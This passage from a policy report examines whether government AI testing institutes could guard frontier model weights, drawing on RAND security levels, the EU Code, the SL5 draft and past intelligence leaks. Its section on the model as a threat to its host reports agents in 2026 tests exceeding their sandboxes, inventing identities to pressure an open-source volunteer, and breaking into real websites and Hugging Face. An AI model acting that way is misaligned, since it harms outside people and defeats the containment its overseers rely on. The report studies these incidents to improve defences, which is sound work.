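| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or one insider with access | Interfaces that make copying hard; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of security |
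| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state resources | Confidential computing; limits on output built into hardware; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, with state resources | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

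RAND describes its top security level, SL5, more cautiously than the others. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most of the operations it is meant to stop, but only that someone "could plausibly" claim the same of an SL5 system.

SL1 and SL2 mostly require good security practice, applied everywhere. SL2 also requires a company to keep its weights in a small number of monitored systems, because it cannot control copies it has lost track of. SL2 does not cover insider threats, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

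Dealing with insiders is a large part of SL3. A company reduces the number of people who can read the weights and gives everyone else an interface for using the model without copying it. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, explained why the number matters in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He imagined a chief executive who is 98% confident in each of 50 employees. If all 50 can read the weights, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak is about 64%. On the same assumptions, limiting access to ten people would reduce that risk to about 18%.

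Nevo used the 98% figure to illustrate how well anyone can know their colleagues, and did not base it on a measured rate of theft. The calculation also treats the employees as independent, though a foreign service that bribes one of them may well approach others. Some experts in the RAND study insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

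At SL4, a company can no longer rely on software for its most critical protections and has to build them into hardware, because a state may know of software flaws that nobody else has found. One of these protections limits how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights. At one megabit per second, a 2.4-terabyte model would take about 222 days to copy instead of five hours, which would give defenders far longer to notice. The experts argued heatedly about this measure too. Some thought it an excellent defence that legitimate users would hardly notice, and others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

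They agreed much more about confidential computing, which keeps a model's memory encrypted while the model runs. An overwhelming number recommended it as the next step for protecting weights, although it was not ready for commercial use in mid-2024.

Under SL5, a company keeps its weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies it needs to serve customers. Rules on moving data would stop even authorised staff from carrying large amounts out of the room. SL5 also includes protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most closely held secrets.

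RAND does not estimate how many years SL4 or SL5 would take, though it says that some of the measures may take years to implement. Only of SL5 does it say that it is "currently not possible" and that achieving all of it will probably require help from the national security community. The follow-up study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues is more pessimistic about level 4. They think that some measures at levels 4 and 5 might be out of reach without government involvement, and they advise companies that may need those levels to start planning buildings, vetting and supply chains now. However, their study is about secrets such as training techniques, which are harder to protect than weights because a researcher can carry them in their head.

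The experts disagreed most about whether the top two levels would work. Some believed that SL3 was enough to keep out any attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND says its analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief. An organisation is harder to protect when its own country's intelligence service wants the weights, because that service can use state power against it. A verifier run by a government, or based in a country that wants the models, would have to account for this.

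### What the EU requires

European law requires some security for weights but does not specify the level. The AI Act requires providers of models that pose systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure, and the Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, sets out how a company can do so. The Code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

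A company that signs the Code writes its own "Security Goal", which identifies the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and may do later. An earlier draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum. The final text sets no minimum level and mentions the RAND study only as an example of guidance that a company can compare its measures with when it reports to the AI Office. A company therefore has to consider whether a state might steal its weights, but has considerable freedom in deciding what to do about it.

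The Code is more specific about individual measures. For unreleased models, signatories commit to the following:

- keeping a secure register of every device and location that holds the weights, with alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device
- encrypting the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypting them only into temporary memory for legitimate use
- limiting the software and people with access, and reviewing the list at least every six months
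- making interfaces harder to steal through, for example by limiting the rate of output
- checking the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could get at the weights
- isolating models so that they cannot copy themselves out

Most of the listed measures correspond to RAND's SL2 and SL3. The list also includes confidential computing, which RAND places in SL4, but only "as appropriate". A company can replace any measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective, and it can introduce the measures in stages as its models become more capable. If someone steals the weights, the company must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved.

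A model is exempt from the commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. Otherwise the commitment lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Lending a copy to a verifier would not end the commitment, so the company should presumably list the verifier's machines in its register. Under the Code, independent evaluators that companies bring in must have "appropriate internal and external information security protocols", but the Code does not specify a security level. The Code's commitments bind only the companies that sign it, so they do not apply to public testers such as the AI Office.

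The United States is still working on technical standards. NIST published a first draft of a security analysis for AI data centres, SP 800-239, in the summer of 2026. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, the draft identifies threats and gaps and proposes basic recommendations. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues for a standard that begins with current best practice and later becomes strict enough to keep out state attackers. Governments could then make compliance a condition of buying from a company or allowing exports.

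### What developers have promised

The largest developers also have their own policies, which set a model's security according to how dangerous it is. RAND reviewed early versions in 2024, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It found that they often defined their levels by the attackers a model should withstand but had no concrete plans for security measures. Revisions in 2025 added detail.

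Anthropic applied a stricter security standard, called ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. At the time, the standard was meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. It did not cover the most sophisticated insiders or any state programme that specifically targeted the company. Its aim was narrower than that of SL3, which covers insiders generally.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale. It recommended security in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, rising to SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. OpenAI's framework required security controls before it deployed a model with "High" capabilities, and also during development for one that reached "Critical". OpenAI described these controls in general terms and did not match them to RAND's levels, which makes its promise harder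 to compare with the other two.

None of the three companies promised SL5 in these documents. A verifier that offered to match their written commitments would have to meet different standards for different developers, and sometimes for two models from the same developer. If it kept all the models on one system, it would make sense to apply the strictest standard to all of them.

### The SL5 Task Force

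The most detailed work on the highest level, SL5, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025. Participants include decision-makers at AI companies, national security leaders, chip providers and data centre operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Lisa Thiergart, one of its leaders, said in a May 2025 talk that the project aimed to give US developers the option of SL5 within three years (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*).

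The group published the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026. It aims to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could switch to it within six months of deciding to. The group is concentrating on what takes longest to arrange, such as secure buildings and new chips. Companies have no obligation to adopt the standard.

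It is intended mainly for a company close to automating its AI research. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive has said AI may be only one to two years from building its own next generation. At that point a model could be worth more to its developer for internal research than as a product. A company that earns less of its income from online customers could more easily afford to disconnect its best model from the internet.

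The design works roughly as follows:

1. The company does its training, research and internal work on a network with no outside connections, in buildings that follow US government rules for handling classified intelligence.
2. Inside that network, it keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, which run only approved and cryptographically signed software.
3. A physical limit on outgoing data prevents anyone from sending the weights out through the connection, even if every other defence fails. Staff have to move larger amounts on encrypted drives.
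4. Only people who have passed the highest of five levels of vetting can enter the protected areas without an escort, and they work in pairs.

Testers who need white-box access would also have to work under these rules, because Thiergart and colleagues place fine-tuning and research on a model's internals inside the enclaves. This would slow down testers who write new tools as they go, since each piece of code must be tested and signed before it can run.

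Some of the equipment developers need for this level of security does not exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's main processor to isolate memory and check code, and that chip makers' security claims for commercial products exclude physical attacks. Current chips also cannot stop someone from extracting data by combining several permitted operations. Developers will have to press chip makers for changes early, because new security features take years to design.

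The personnel rules might be even harder to meet. Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting scheme the strongest feasible private-sector substitute for government clearances, but they leave open whether it is good enough against OC5. Companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers. Government testing institutes may find vetting easier than developers do. The draft also leaves open whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state. If not, developers might be unable to train one model across several data centres.

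RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that operators could use proven technology today to build a data centre that only runs finished models, with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. This is more optimistic than RAND's earlier verdict on SL5, but the two are consistent because the earlier verdict concerned companies that also have to train models and serve the public. A verifier's work is closer to just running finished models, though fixed software would suit standard tests better than open-ended research.

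### Where developers are thought to stand

If RAND was right that no one could meet SL5 in 2024, no frontier developer did. The task force's work suggests that this was still true in March 2026, since its members were drafting the requirements and some of the hardware was missing. The task force thanks Anthropic's deputy head of security and OpenAI's head of security, among others, for contributing. Thiergart and colleagues caution that contributors do not necessarily endorse the document, but the involvement of these two suggests that both companies regard SL5 as future work.

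The evidence about the lower levels is weaker, because it consists of informed opinions from two studies, neither of which involved inspecting a company's systems. RAND wrote in 2024, citing its interviews with experts, that many organisations had already adopted many of the measures, especially at the lower levels. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that the lower-level measures match best practice that most frontier developers "might already be implementing". They describe the third level as something companies could begin to implement now, which implies that not all of them have finished it.

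Nevo was more critical in his 2024 interview. He called the software used for machine learning "shockingly insecure" and said it was some way short of even ordinary industry practice. He said the code that runs on AI chips is not usually audited, and that training software depends on a large amount of third-party code, some of it labelled as unsuitable for secure environments. This is again one expert's judgement, now two years old, but developers cannot quickly replace software that all their work depends on.

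An informal estimate from this evidence is that the leading developers meet SL2 and much of SL3 but fall well short of SL4. The estimate could be wrong in either direction, because a company may have defences it keeps secret or gaps it does not know about. A single rating also hides uneven security. RAND stresses that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another, so poor staff vetting would limit a company's overall security even if its encryption were excellent.

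Developers are working on the higher levels. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles and risks for running models under confidential computing, one of the main SL4 measures, but it doesn't show that Anthropic protects its models this way in practice. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo has since called for a national programme to reach SL5, and IAPS warns that important defences against states remain underfunded. Better evidence of developers' actual security may come from the external auditors that leading companies agreed to hire by the end of 2026, if the auditors examine security and publish their findings.

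### Two standards for a verifier

A government could therefore hold a verifier either to a written standard or to the security that developers actually have, and the same verifier could pass one test and fail the other. For example, if the estimate above is right, an institute that fully meets SL3 would guard a copy of the weights at least as well as a typical frontier developer does. It would still fall short of the SL4 that Google DeepMind recommended for a model able to automate AI research, and much further short of SL5. A state that made stealing the weights a top priority could probably take them from either the institute or the developer.

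The fairer way to judge whether a verifier is the weaker target is to compare its security with the developer's actual security. If a government demanded SL5 from an institute while the developer remained at SL2, it could delay testing for years, and a determined thief could still steal the weights from the developer. But this comparison can make poor security look acceptable merely because it is common. A second copy of the weights also adds some risk, so a verifier has reason to guard its copy better than the developer guards the original.

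The written standard is the better guide to whether a model would be safe from a particular attacker, and it matters more as models become more dangerous. Outsiders can also check it more easily, because a government can publish the security level it expects of an institute, while developers rarely reveal enough to show what level they meet.

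## Could a government testing institute provide the same security?

A testing institute that took custody of model weights could probably reach SL3 with its own staff and systems, which is roughly where outsiders estimate the leading developers are. It could meet much of SL4 only inside a defence or intelligence facility, and nobody can yet meet SL5. AISI and CAISI seem to work mainly through remote access, so they may not need to meet these levels today. They would need to if they received copies of the weights by law, or if they moved their tests to networks that cannot connect to a developer's servers.

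### The requirements, level by level

The table sorts the main requirements by who could meet them. The sorting is a judgement based on RAND's list of measures and public facts about the two institutes, since a proper rating would require inspecting their systems.

| Level | An institute alone | Only in a defence or intelligence facility | Nowhere yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Few people with access to the weights; interfaces that make copying hard; two layers of security | Deeper vetting and an experienced insider-threat team (helpful but not essential) | Nothing major |
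| SL4 | Confidential computing, as far as chips on sale allow; hardware limits on output | Counter-intelligence; strongly guarded buildings; warning of state operations | Possibly some hardware protections |
| SL5 | Very little | Shielded rooms; isolated networks; cleared staff working in pairs | Chips that resist physical attack; proven long-distance links |

A small institute has an advantage at SL3, where much of the work is limiting employees' access to the weights. Most testers only send inputs and read outputs, so a few system administrators could be the only people who handle the weights. A developer also has researchers who train and modify the model. White-box testing would reduce the institute's advantage because more of its staff would work closely with the weights.

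At SL4, an institute would buy its chips from the same companies as the developers and so have the same weaknesses. The limit on outgoing data would restrict white-box testing more than testing based on a model's written answers, which are small enough to pass easily through a one-megabit connection. Activations are much larger. If a model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers for every word or word fragment, recording all of them for a million fragments would fill two terabytes, almost as much as the weights of a very large model, and take about six months to send out. White-box testers would have to analyze the activations inside the protected system and take out only summaries.

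Much of the draft SL5 standard copies what governments already do. Thiergart and colleagues take their building rules from the US intelligence community's specification for rooms that hold its most sensitive secrets. The rooms have no ordinary windows or wireless devices, shielding stops radio signals from escaping, and visitors enter through double-door vestibules. If staff leave sensitive material outside locked containers, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes. A government facility would have official approval and security clearances, whereas the draft standard has the company's chief security officer approve the room and relies on the company's own vetting.

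However, a room built for secret documents may not have the power and cooling to run a frontier model. A 2.4-terabyte model would need at least 13 AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights, and more to run many tests at once. That is a small number by an AI company's standards, so running one model is feasible. Chip security is a harder problem, because SL5 requires secure chips that nobody sells yet, and a government facility cannot supply them.

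### What a government can add

Personnel security is probably the largest advantage, because a government institute can already ask the state to vet its staff. Thiergart and colleagues also point out that US organisations handling classified information must run insider-threat programmes, which combine computer monitoring with personnel records and other warning signs. An institute inside such an organisation could join that programme. Clearances reduce the risk from insiders but do not remove it, as the long history of leaks by cleared officials shows.

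Governments also know about state attacks that never became public, so a developer that plans from published cases is missing much of the evidence. The AI Security Institute said in 2024 that state evaluators have a unique ability to use national security information in their assessments. It was describing an advantage in testing, but the same access to intelligence could help an institute protect itself.

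After an incident in July 2026, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months and redesigned its security with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute had finished the first phase of this work by 1 October and could resume most of its testing. This suggests that a government institute can call on experts from a much larger security organisation, although AISI did so here after an incident.

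A testing institute doesn't have to serve millions of customers as the developer does, so it could keep its only copy of the model in one room, switch the machines off between tests and delete the weights when it finished. This gives it a security advantage over the developer that doesn't depend on better technology.

Most of these strengths belong to the wider government, so an institute has them only to the extent that other agencies share them. That may be happening in the United States. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the models in CAISI's newest agreements "will be tested in classified environments", though NIST says only that the agreements support such tests. If CAISI uses another agency's facility, that agency's security matters more than CAISI's own.

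### Staff and money

RAND models a standard operation by a leading cyber power as 100 specialists working for a year with $10 million. According to The New York Times, AISI employs about that many people, and CAISI was due to receive about that much money in 2026. AISI is much better funded, with £360 million (about $480 million) of government backing, but that has to pay for research and testing as well as security, and it is less than half the $1 billion that RAND allows for a top-priority operation. A defender doesn't have to outspend an attacker, particularly if it can borrow a guarded building, but CAISI's budget alone could hardly pay for an SL4 facility.

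An institute would also need 11 people to guard a room around the clock with one of the SL5 draft's two-person teams. Two people at all hours comes to 17,520 working hours a year, and each employee works about 1,600. Those 11 people would equal a tenth of AISI's staff, not counting anyone who tests models. The institute could reduce the number by locking the room at night, but long automated tests often run overnight.

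Recruiting the right people is harder still. AISI can pay staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down packages worth millions at AI companies, according to The New York Times. People who accept a large pay cut for public service may well be more trustworthy than average, but some describe the job as a "tour of duty", which implies that they will eventually leave. When they do, they take with them knowledge of how the institute guards its systems, and their replacements need vetting. The SL5 draft proposes restricting what the most trusted staff can do after they leave, which could make recruitment harder for an employer that already pays less than AI companies.

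A foreign institute might not be given a copy of a model even if its security were excellent. In October 2026, The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentioned reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The British AI minister said that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology cannot assume its access is permanent.

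### Contractors and stolen logins

Testing institutes also depend on outsiders. In early 2024 AISI had about two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. It has grown since, but no single institute is likely to employ enough of the specialists that biological, nuclear and cyber testing require. The institute's security would depend on the security of every partner with a login, and any partner given a copy of the weights would have to be as secure as the institute itself.

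Hurel and colleagues collect cases that show how contractors can expose sensitive material without any break-in at the developer. A company working for Anthropic left a folder of guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models open to the public, though nobody is known to have misused it. In August 2025 attackers stole login tokens from the supplier of an AI chatbot and used them to take large amounts of customer data from other companies' systems. Hurel and colleagues also warn about access that remains active after a contract ends. None of these examples involves stolen weights, and the study covers private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators. A government institute could still make the same mistakes, because it manages partners and logins in much the same way.

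METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for leading developers, had a near miss of this kind in 2026. In March attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models (METR, 2026). The Stack reports that a METR researcher had accidentally exposed the key while running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The attackers used the key for three weeks and spent about $600,000 worth of credits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. In May METR saw attackers probe its public systems and try, but fail, to reach internal data. METR believes that the attackers in either incident obtained nothing sensitive.

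METR took so long to notice partly because the developer had given it the credits for free, so it received no bill. Its staff had also become used to strange errors, which The Stack links to METR's frequent large tests and early access to models. A government institute would have similar traffic. Evaluators send huge numbers of odd and often dangerous requests, so even their normal activity can look suspicious.

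The thieves could use the models but not copy them, as with the key that xAI exposed, and anyone could already pay to use these models. If the thieves' key had given access to an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, they could have used that model for three weeks. Developers can reduce this risk with keys that expire quickly or work only from approved machines.

### A cyber evaluation on an isolated network

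The strongest protection for a copy of the weights is a network with no outside connection, but this makes some tests harder to run. A cyber evaluation, for example, needs more from the outside world than a list of questions does. In a typical test, an AI agent attacks a simulated company network and tries to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The table lists what such a test needs and how cutting the outside connection affects each item.

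| What the test needs | Effect of isolation | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| A model with its cyber filters switched off | Removes access through the developer's servers | A copy installed inside |
| A simulated network to attack | None | Not needed |
| Tools that the agent downloads as it works | Removed | A library of tools loaded in advance |
| The live internet, which a real attacker would use | Removed | Stored copies of websites |
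| Changes to the testing software | Slowed | Checking and signing each change before use |
| New versions of the model | Slowed | Delivery on encrypted drives |
| Quick repairs and retests with the developer | Slowed or removed | Cleared developer staff on site |
| Outside specialists | Removed unless cleared or escorted | Specialists who write tests elsewhere |

The first row matters most for theft, because an institute that could run the same test remotely might not need its own copy of the weights. Moving to an isolated network would reduce some risks for that institute but create the risk of losing the weights. An isolated network makes more sense when the test is secret, as with the NNSA's nuclear questions, or when the institute doesn't want the developer to see what it asks.

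Without internet access, an institute could probably still run most of its tests on a stored copy of the web, if a developer can train agents on one. After its own incidents, OpenAI decided to train its frontier models without a live connection and built an "offline world" of stored web pages for its agents to browse. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* quotes the company as saying that the live internet is unnecessary for training and "most evaluation". This is OpenAI's judgement about its own work, and the company has a business reason to make offline training succeed.

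The remaining tests involve live services. In 2025, CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent and found flaws that could have let an intruder impersonate a user on other websites where the user had logged in. A sealed room could imitate those websites but would not contain the actual product. According to OpenAI, CAISI first thought the flaws were unexploitable and found a way to use them only after further analysis. Work like that benefits from weeks of access to a running system and quick conversations with the people who built it.

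The SL5 draft's slow approval of new code would hamper white-box testers, but it doesn't have to affect every cyber test. Thiergart and colleagues allow experiments written by AI models to run in confined environments outside the enclave, on the same isolated network. A cyber test could keep the model inside the enclave and run the simulated network in one of these environments.

Staff would also have to screen everything they brought in. Thiergart and colleagues require incoming data to wait in a separate area until it has passed automated checks and, where necessary, human review. Cyber evaluations need hacking tools, many of which a scanner would flag as malicious. Reviewers would have to approve these case by case, which would take time from the same small group of cleared staff.

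Testing more models adds to the institute's work. AISI's July 2026 exercise compared seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs. To repeat it on an isolated network, the institute might have to install seven sets of weights. If each set took up 2.4 terabytes, the institute would need at least 91 chips to keep them all loaded, or would have to load them one at a time. Developers often revise a model several times before release, so a copy that took two weeks to deliver and approve could be out of date by the time testing began.

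An institute could lose some of its outside experts if it moved to a classified site. Clearances take time and are often easier for citizens to get, while AI researchers come from many countries. An American leads one of AISI's teams of simulated attackers, for example, according to the New York Times. The SL5 draft allows escorted visits by people without clearance, which might work for a biologist's short visit, but an institute with 22 partner organisations would soon have too few escorts.

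An institute could instead ask outside experts to write tests and have a small cleared team run them. The experts would not see the model's full answers, so they might miss a scoring mistake or an unexpected result that deserved another test. The institute could also send experts to the developer. According to Willison (2026), METR staff spent six days at OpenAI's premises investigating how OpenAI's agents had behaved in a July hacking incident. They could examine sensitive material there without METR having to guard it. A short visit suits an investigation better than it suits months of testing, and the developer controls what visitors can see.

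An institute could test most model abilities remotely with its usual partners and use a classified site only for tests with secret questions or results. This would limit the number of people with access to the weights and preserve most of the outside expertise. The drawback is that a small cleared team would run the tests where a mistake mattered most.

### The model as a threat to its host

Most security plans assume a human thief, but a testing institute also has to consider that a model might try to copy itself out, because the institute gives capable agents difficult tasks and hacking tools and turns off the agents' usual filters. Thiergart and colleagues class such a model as a distinct kind of insider threat. They say defences against states largely cover this threat, but their first draft includes no measures specific to it.

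AISI found out in July 2026 that its arrangements were inadequate. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes ten runs, out of the 122, in which agents went beyond the simulated network they had been told to attack and acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented identities to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it said that agents had come close to succeeding in several cases.

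Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These rates are not general measures of either model, because they come from a single exercise in which some of the instructions wrongly implied that the agent could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. However, AISI noted that agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

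AISI deliberately gave the agents in its test environment internet access so that they could download tools, but did not tell them what they were forbidden to do with it. No agent broke out of the environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time and no longer is. AISI accepted that it had not revisited the decision to allow this access quickly enough as models became more capable.

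Irregular, a private security company that tests models for several developers, made a different mistake. It told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. According to OpenAI (2026), the fictional target of one exercise shared its name with a real website, and the model broke into that website, apparently believing it was part of the test. Irregular also reported related incidents with other companies' models in the same environment. A fault at one shared evaluator can therefore affect several developers.

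In July, models being tested, again without their usual safeguards, escaped an isolated environment at OpenAI through a software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. In September another OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to be offline. On this evidence, OpenAI had at least as much trouble containing its agents as AISI did, which weakens any argument that models are safely contained as long as they stay with their developer.

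AISI's security team saw unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, and within an hour the institute had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. But the unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July, and the team found it through general monitoring because AISI had no live monitoring of the tests. AISI has since added live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, and it checks that the agent can solve each task by the intended route. AISI (2026) now says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

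The incidents are evidence about containment, but much weaker evidence about the theft of weights. AISI's and OpenAI's accounts of the outside tests describe agents misusing internet connections and other people's accounts, with no sign that anyone copied a model. AISI also reports that no agent attacked its own systems. If the model runs on the developer's servers, an institute that contains agents badly may still have no weights to lose. If the institute holds the weights, a bribed administrator could steal them even when the agents are perfectly contained.

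The two problems become more closely connected when the institute has custody of the weights. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that when an agent uses a tool, such as a program for writing code, the action takes place in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. The weights can be on another machine or in another country. An agent that escapes a sandbox at an institute using remote access might reach the institute's files and logins. If the institute keeps the weights on the same network, the agent might reach those too.

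AISI ran its July tests in virtual machines, which use software to separate one computer into several. Engadget reports that OpenAI's simulated attackers later found ways out of the virtual machines that isolated OpenAI's own agents, and found weaknesses in almost every service that still had limited internet access. OpenAI says it has fixed or disclosed the flaws, but an institute would be unwise to rely on such software as the only barrier between an agent and the model's weights. It could run the agent's tools on separate hardware and connect them to the model through a link that carries only text.

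In the hour that AISI needed to shut everything down, a thief or an agent with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could send out 450 gigabytes, enough for a copy of a smaller frontier model. If outgoing data were limited to one megabit per second, they could send only 450 megabytes in that time.

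## How well have governments and international bodies kept comparable secrets?

No testing institute has a public record of guarding model weights, so the closest evidence comes from how well other public bodies have guarded secrets that a foreign state or a disgruntled employee would want. Intelligence agencies are the most favourable comparison, because they already have the vetted staff, guarded buildings and isolated networks that a testing institute would hope to borrow. Regulators' work is closer to a verifier's because they hold companies' secrets, and international bodies most resemble a treaty agency. All three kinds of body have lost material they meant to keep, but some of these losses are much more relevant to weights than others.

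### Intelligence agencies

Edward Snowden was a contractor who administered computer systems for the NSA in Hawaii. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) dates his mass downloading from July 2012 and puts the total at more than 1.5 million classified documents. His employer reported him to the NSA's security office in June 2013, after he failed to return from leave. The first newspaper article based on his documents appeared the same day.

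None of Snowden's methods required advanced skill. He used two ordinary download programs that the NSA provided for administrators, searched colleagues' personal drives, and asked several co-workers for their login details. His job involved moving large numbers of files between servers, so the copying set off no alerts. When a fellow administrator noticed how full his drive was and asked about it, he gave an explanation that fitted his duties. After he moved to a job with access to more documents, he drove back to his old office after hours because the computer there let him copy files out.

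The CIA had employed Snowden earlier, and in 2010 it refused to give him access to its information again. His background check the following year did not include contacting his former CIA supervisor, which might have alerted the NSA. The House Intelligence Committee concluded that simple measures, such as disabling removable drives and requiring two people for each transfer to a removable drive, would have greatly reduced or prevented the loss. The NSA drew up a list of improvements, but four were still unfinished in August 2016. The committee's review is hostile to Snowden, and its staff did not interview him or his colleagues. Its account of the technical failures relies on the NSA's own records of what he copied and how, so that part is probably more reliable than its account of his character.

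The CIA lost its hacking tools in a similar way. WikiLeaks began publishing material about them in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), part of which became public through court filings and a 2020 letter from Senator Ron Wyden, estimates that an employee took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes in spring 2016. The range is wide because the network where the CIA developed the tools did not monitor users' activity. Users shared administrators' passwords, could attach removable drives with few restrictions, and could read old data indefinitely.

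The task force called day-to-day security "woefully lax", yet the network had passed the CIA's certification and met every requirement in force at the time. The unit had prioritized building tools over protecting them, and it ran its own systems outside the central computing department to work faster. A team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities could easily do the same. The task force recommended separating the most dangerous tools from one another and limiting access to each to the people who needed it. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for that and other crimes.

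In April 2023, ten years after Snowden's leaks, the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old airman who maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit in Massachusetts. He had been sharing classified material with an online chat group for more than a year. The US Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit* describes an inspector general's inquiry, which found that some of Teixeira's colleagues had known he was looking at intelligence he did not need and had not fully reported it. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, and a court later sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison.

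Other insiders took secrets home, apparently without meaning to pass them on. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, did so for about two decades, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*. Agents found the material in his house, his car and an unlocked shed. Prosecutors first estimated that he had taken 50 terabytes, but NTD reports that they later cut that estimate significantly. The Associated Press' *Mystery of NSA leak lingers as stolen document case winds up* (2019) notes that prosecutors never charged him with disclosing any of it, and that his lawyers called him a compulsive hoarder. The NSA has since increased its monitoring of employees, though its head of security said the insider risk would never fall to zero.

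An employee who takes secrets home can expose them without meaning to. Nghia Pho, who developed hacking tools for the NSA, removed "massive troves" of classified information, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention*. He kept some of it on a home computer running antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Russian hackers allegedly used that software to steal the files in 2015, according to The Hacker News. Kaspersky has denied helping them.

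Nobody has publicly established who was behind the most damaging of these losses. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools. It announced an auction for the rest but later gave many of them away. The US government believes North Korea and Russia used the tools in attacks that hit businesses, hospitals and cities around the world. One of the tools exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months before the WannaCry attack of May 2017, but many organisations had not installed the fix.

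The thief may have been an insider, an outsider, or an outsider who took advantage of an insider's mistake. According to a Reuters report in Fortune (2016), investigators in September 2016 were concentrating on the theory that an NSA operative had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer and Russian hackers had found them there. Schneier (2017) argued in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* that a state was responsible, but he also saw a problem with the Russian theory, because the tools were worth much more to a spy service while they were secret. Former NSA employees suspect a current or former colleague, according to *Hakerzy widma. Zagadka cyberbezpieczeństwa, której nikt nie rozwiązał*, a 2026 article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. The leaks continued while Martin was in custody, which counts against him as the source. Ten years later, prosecutors have charged nobody with the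 theft.

### Civil agencies and regulators

Civil agencies usually work on networks connected to the internet, and most of their known losses have been to outside hackers. The largest was at the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which kept the results of background checks on government workers. According to SecurityWeek, hackers believed to be based in China took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints and the details of about 21.5 million people who had undergone checks.

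The House Oversight Committee published *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) after a year-long investigation. OPM's inspector general had warned since at least 2005 that the agency's systems were highly vulnerable. Identity Week dates the first intrusion to July 2012, but OPM did not learn of a breach until March 2014, when a government response team passed on a warning from a third party. While OPM was watching that intruder, another entered with a contractor's login and later took the background-check files. Krebs (2016) summarises the committee's findings as a series of blunders ranging from senior leadership to outdated technology. OPM's director resigned, and the government made the Defense Department responsible for the computer systems used in background checks.

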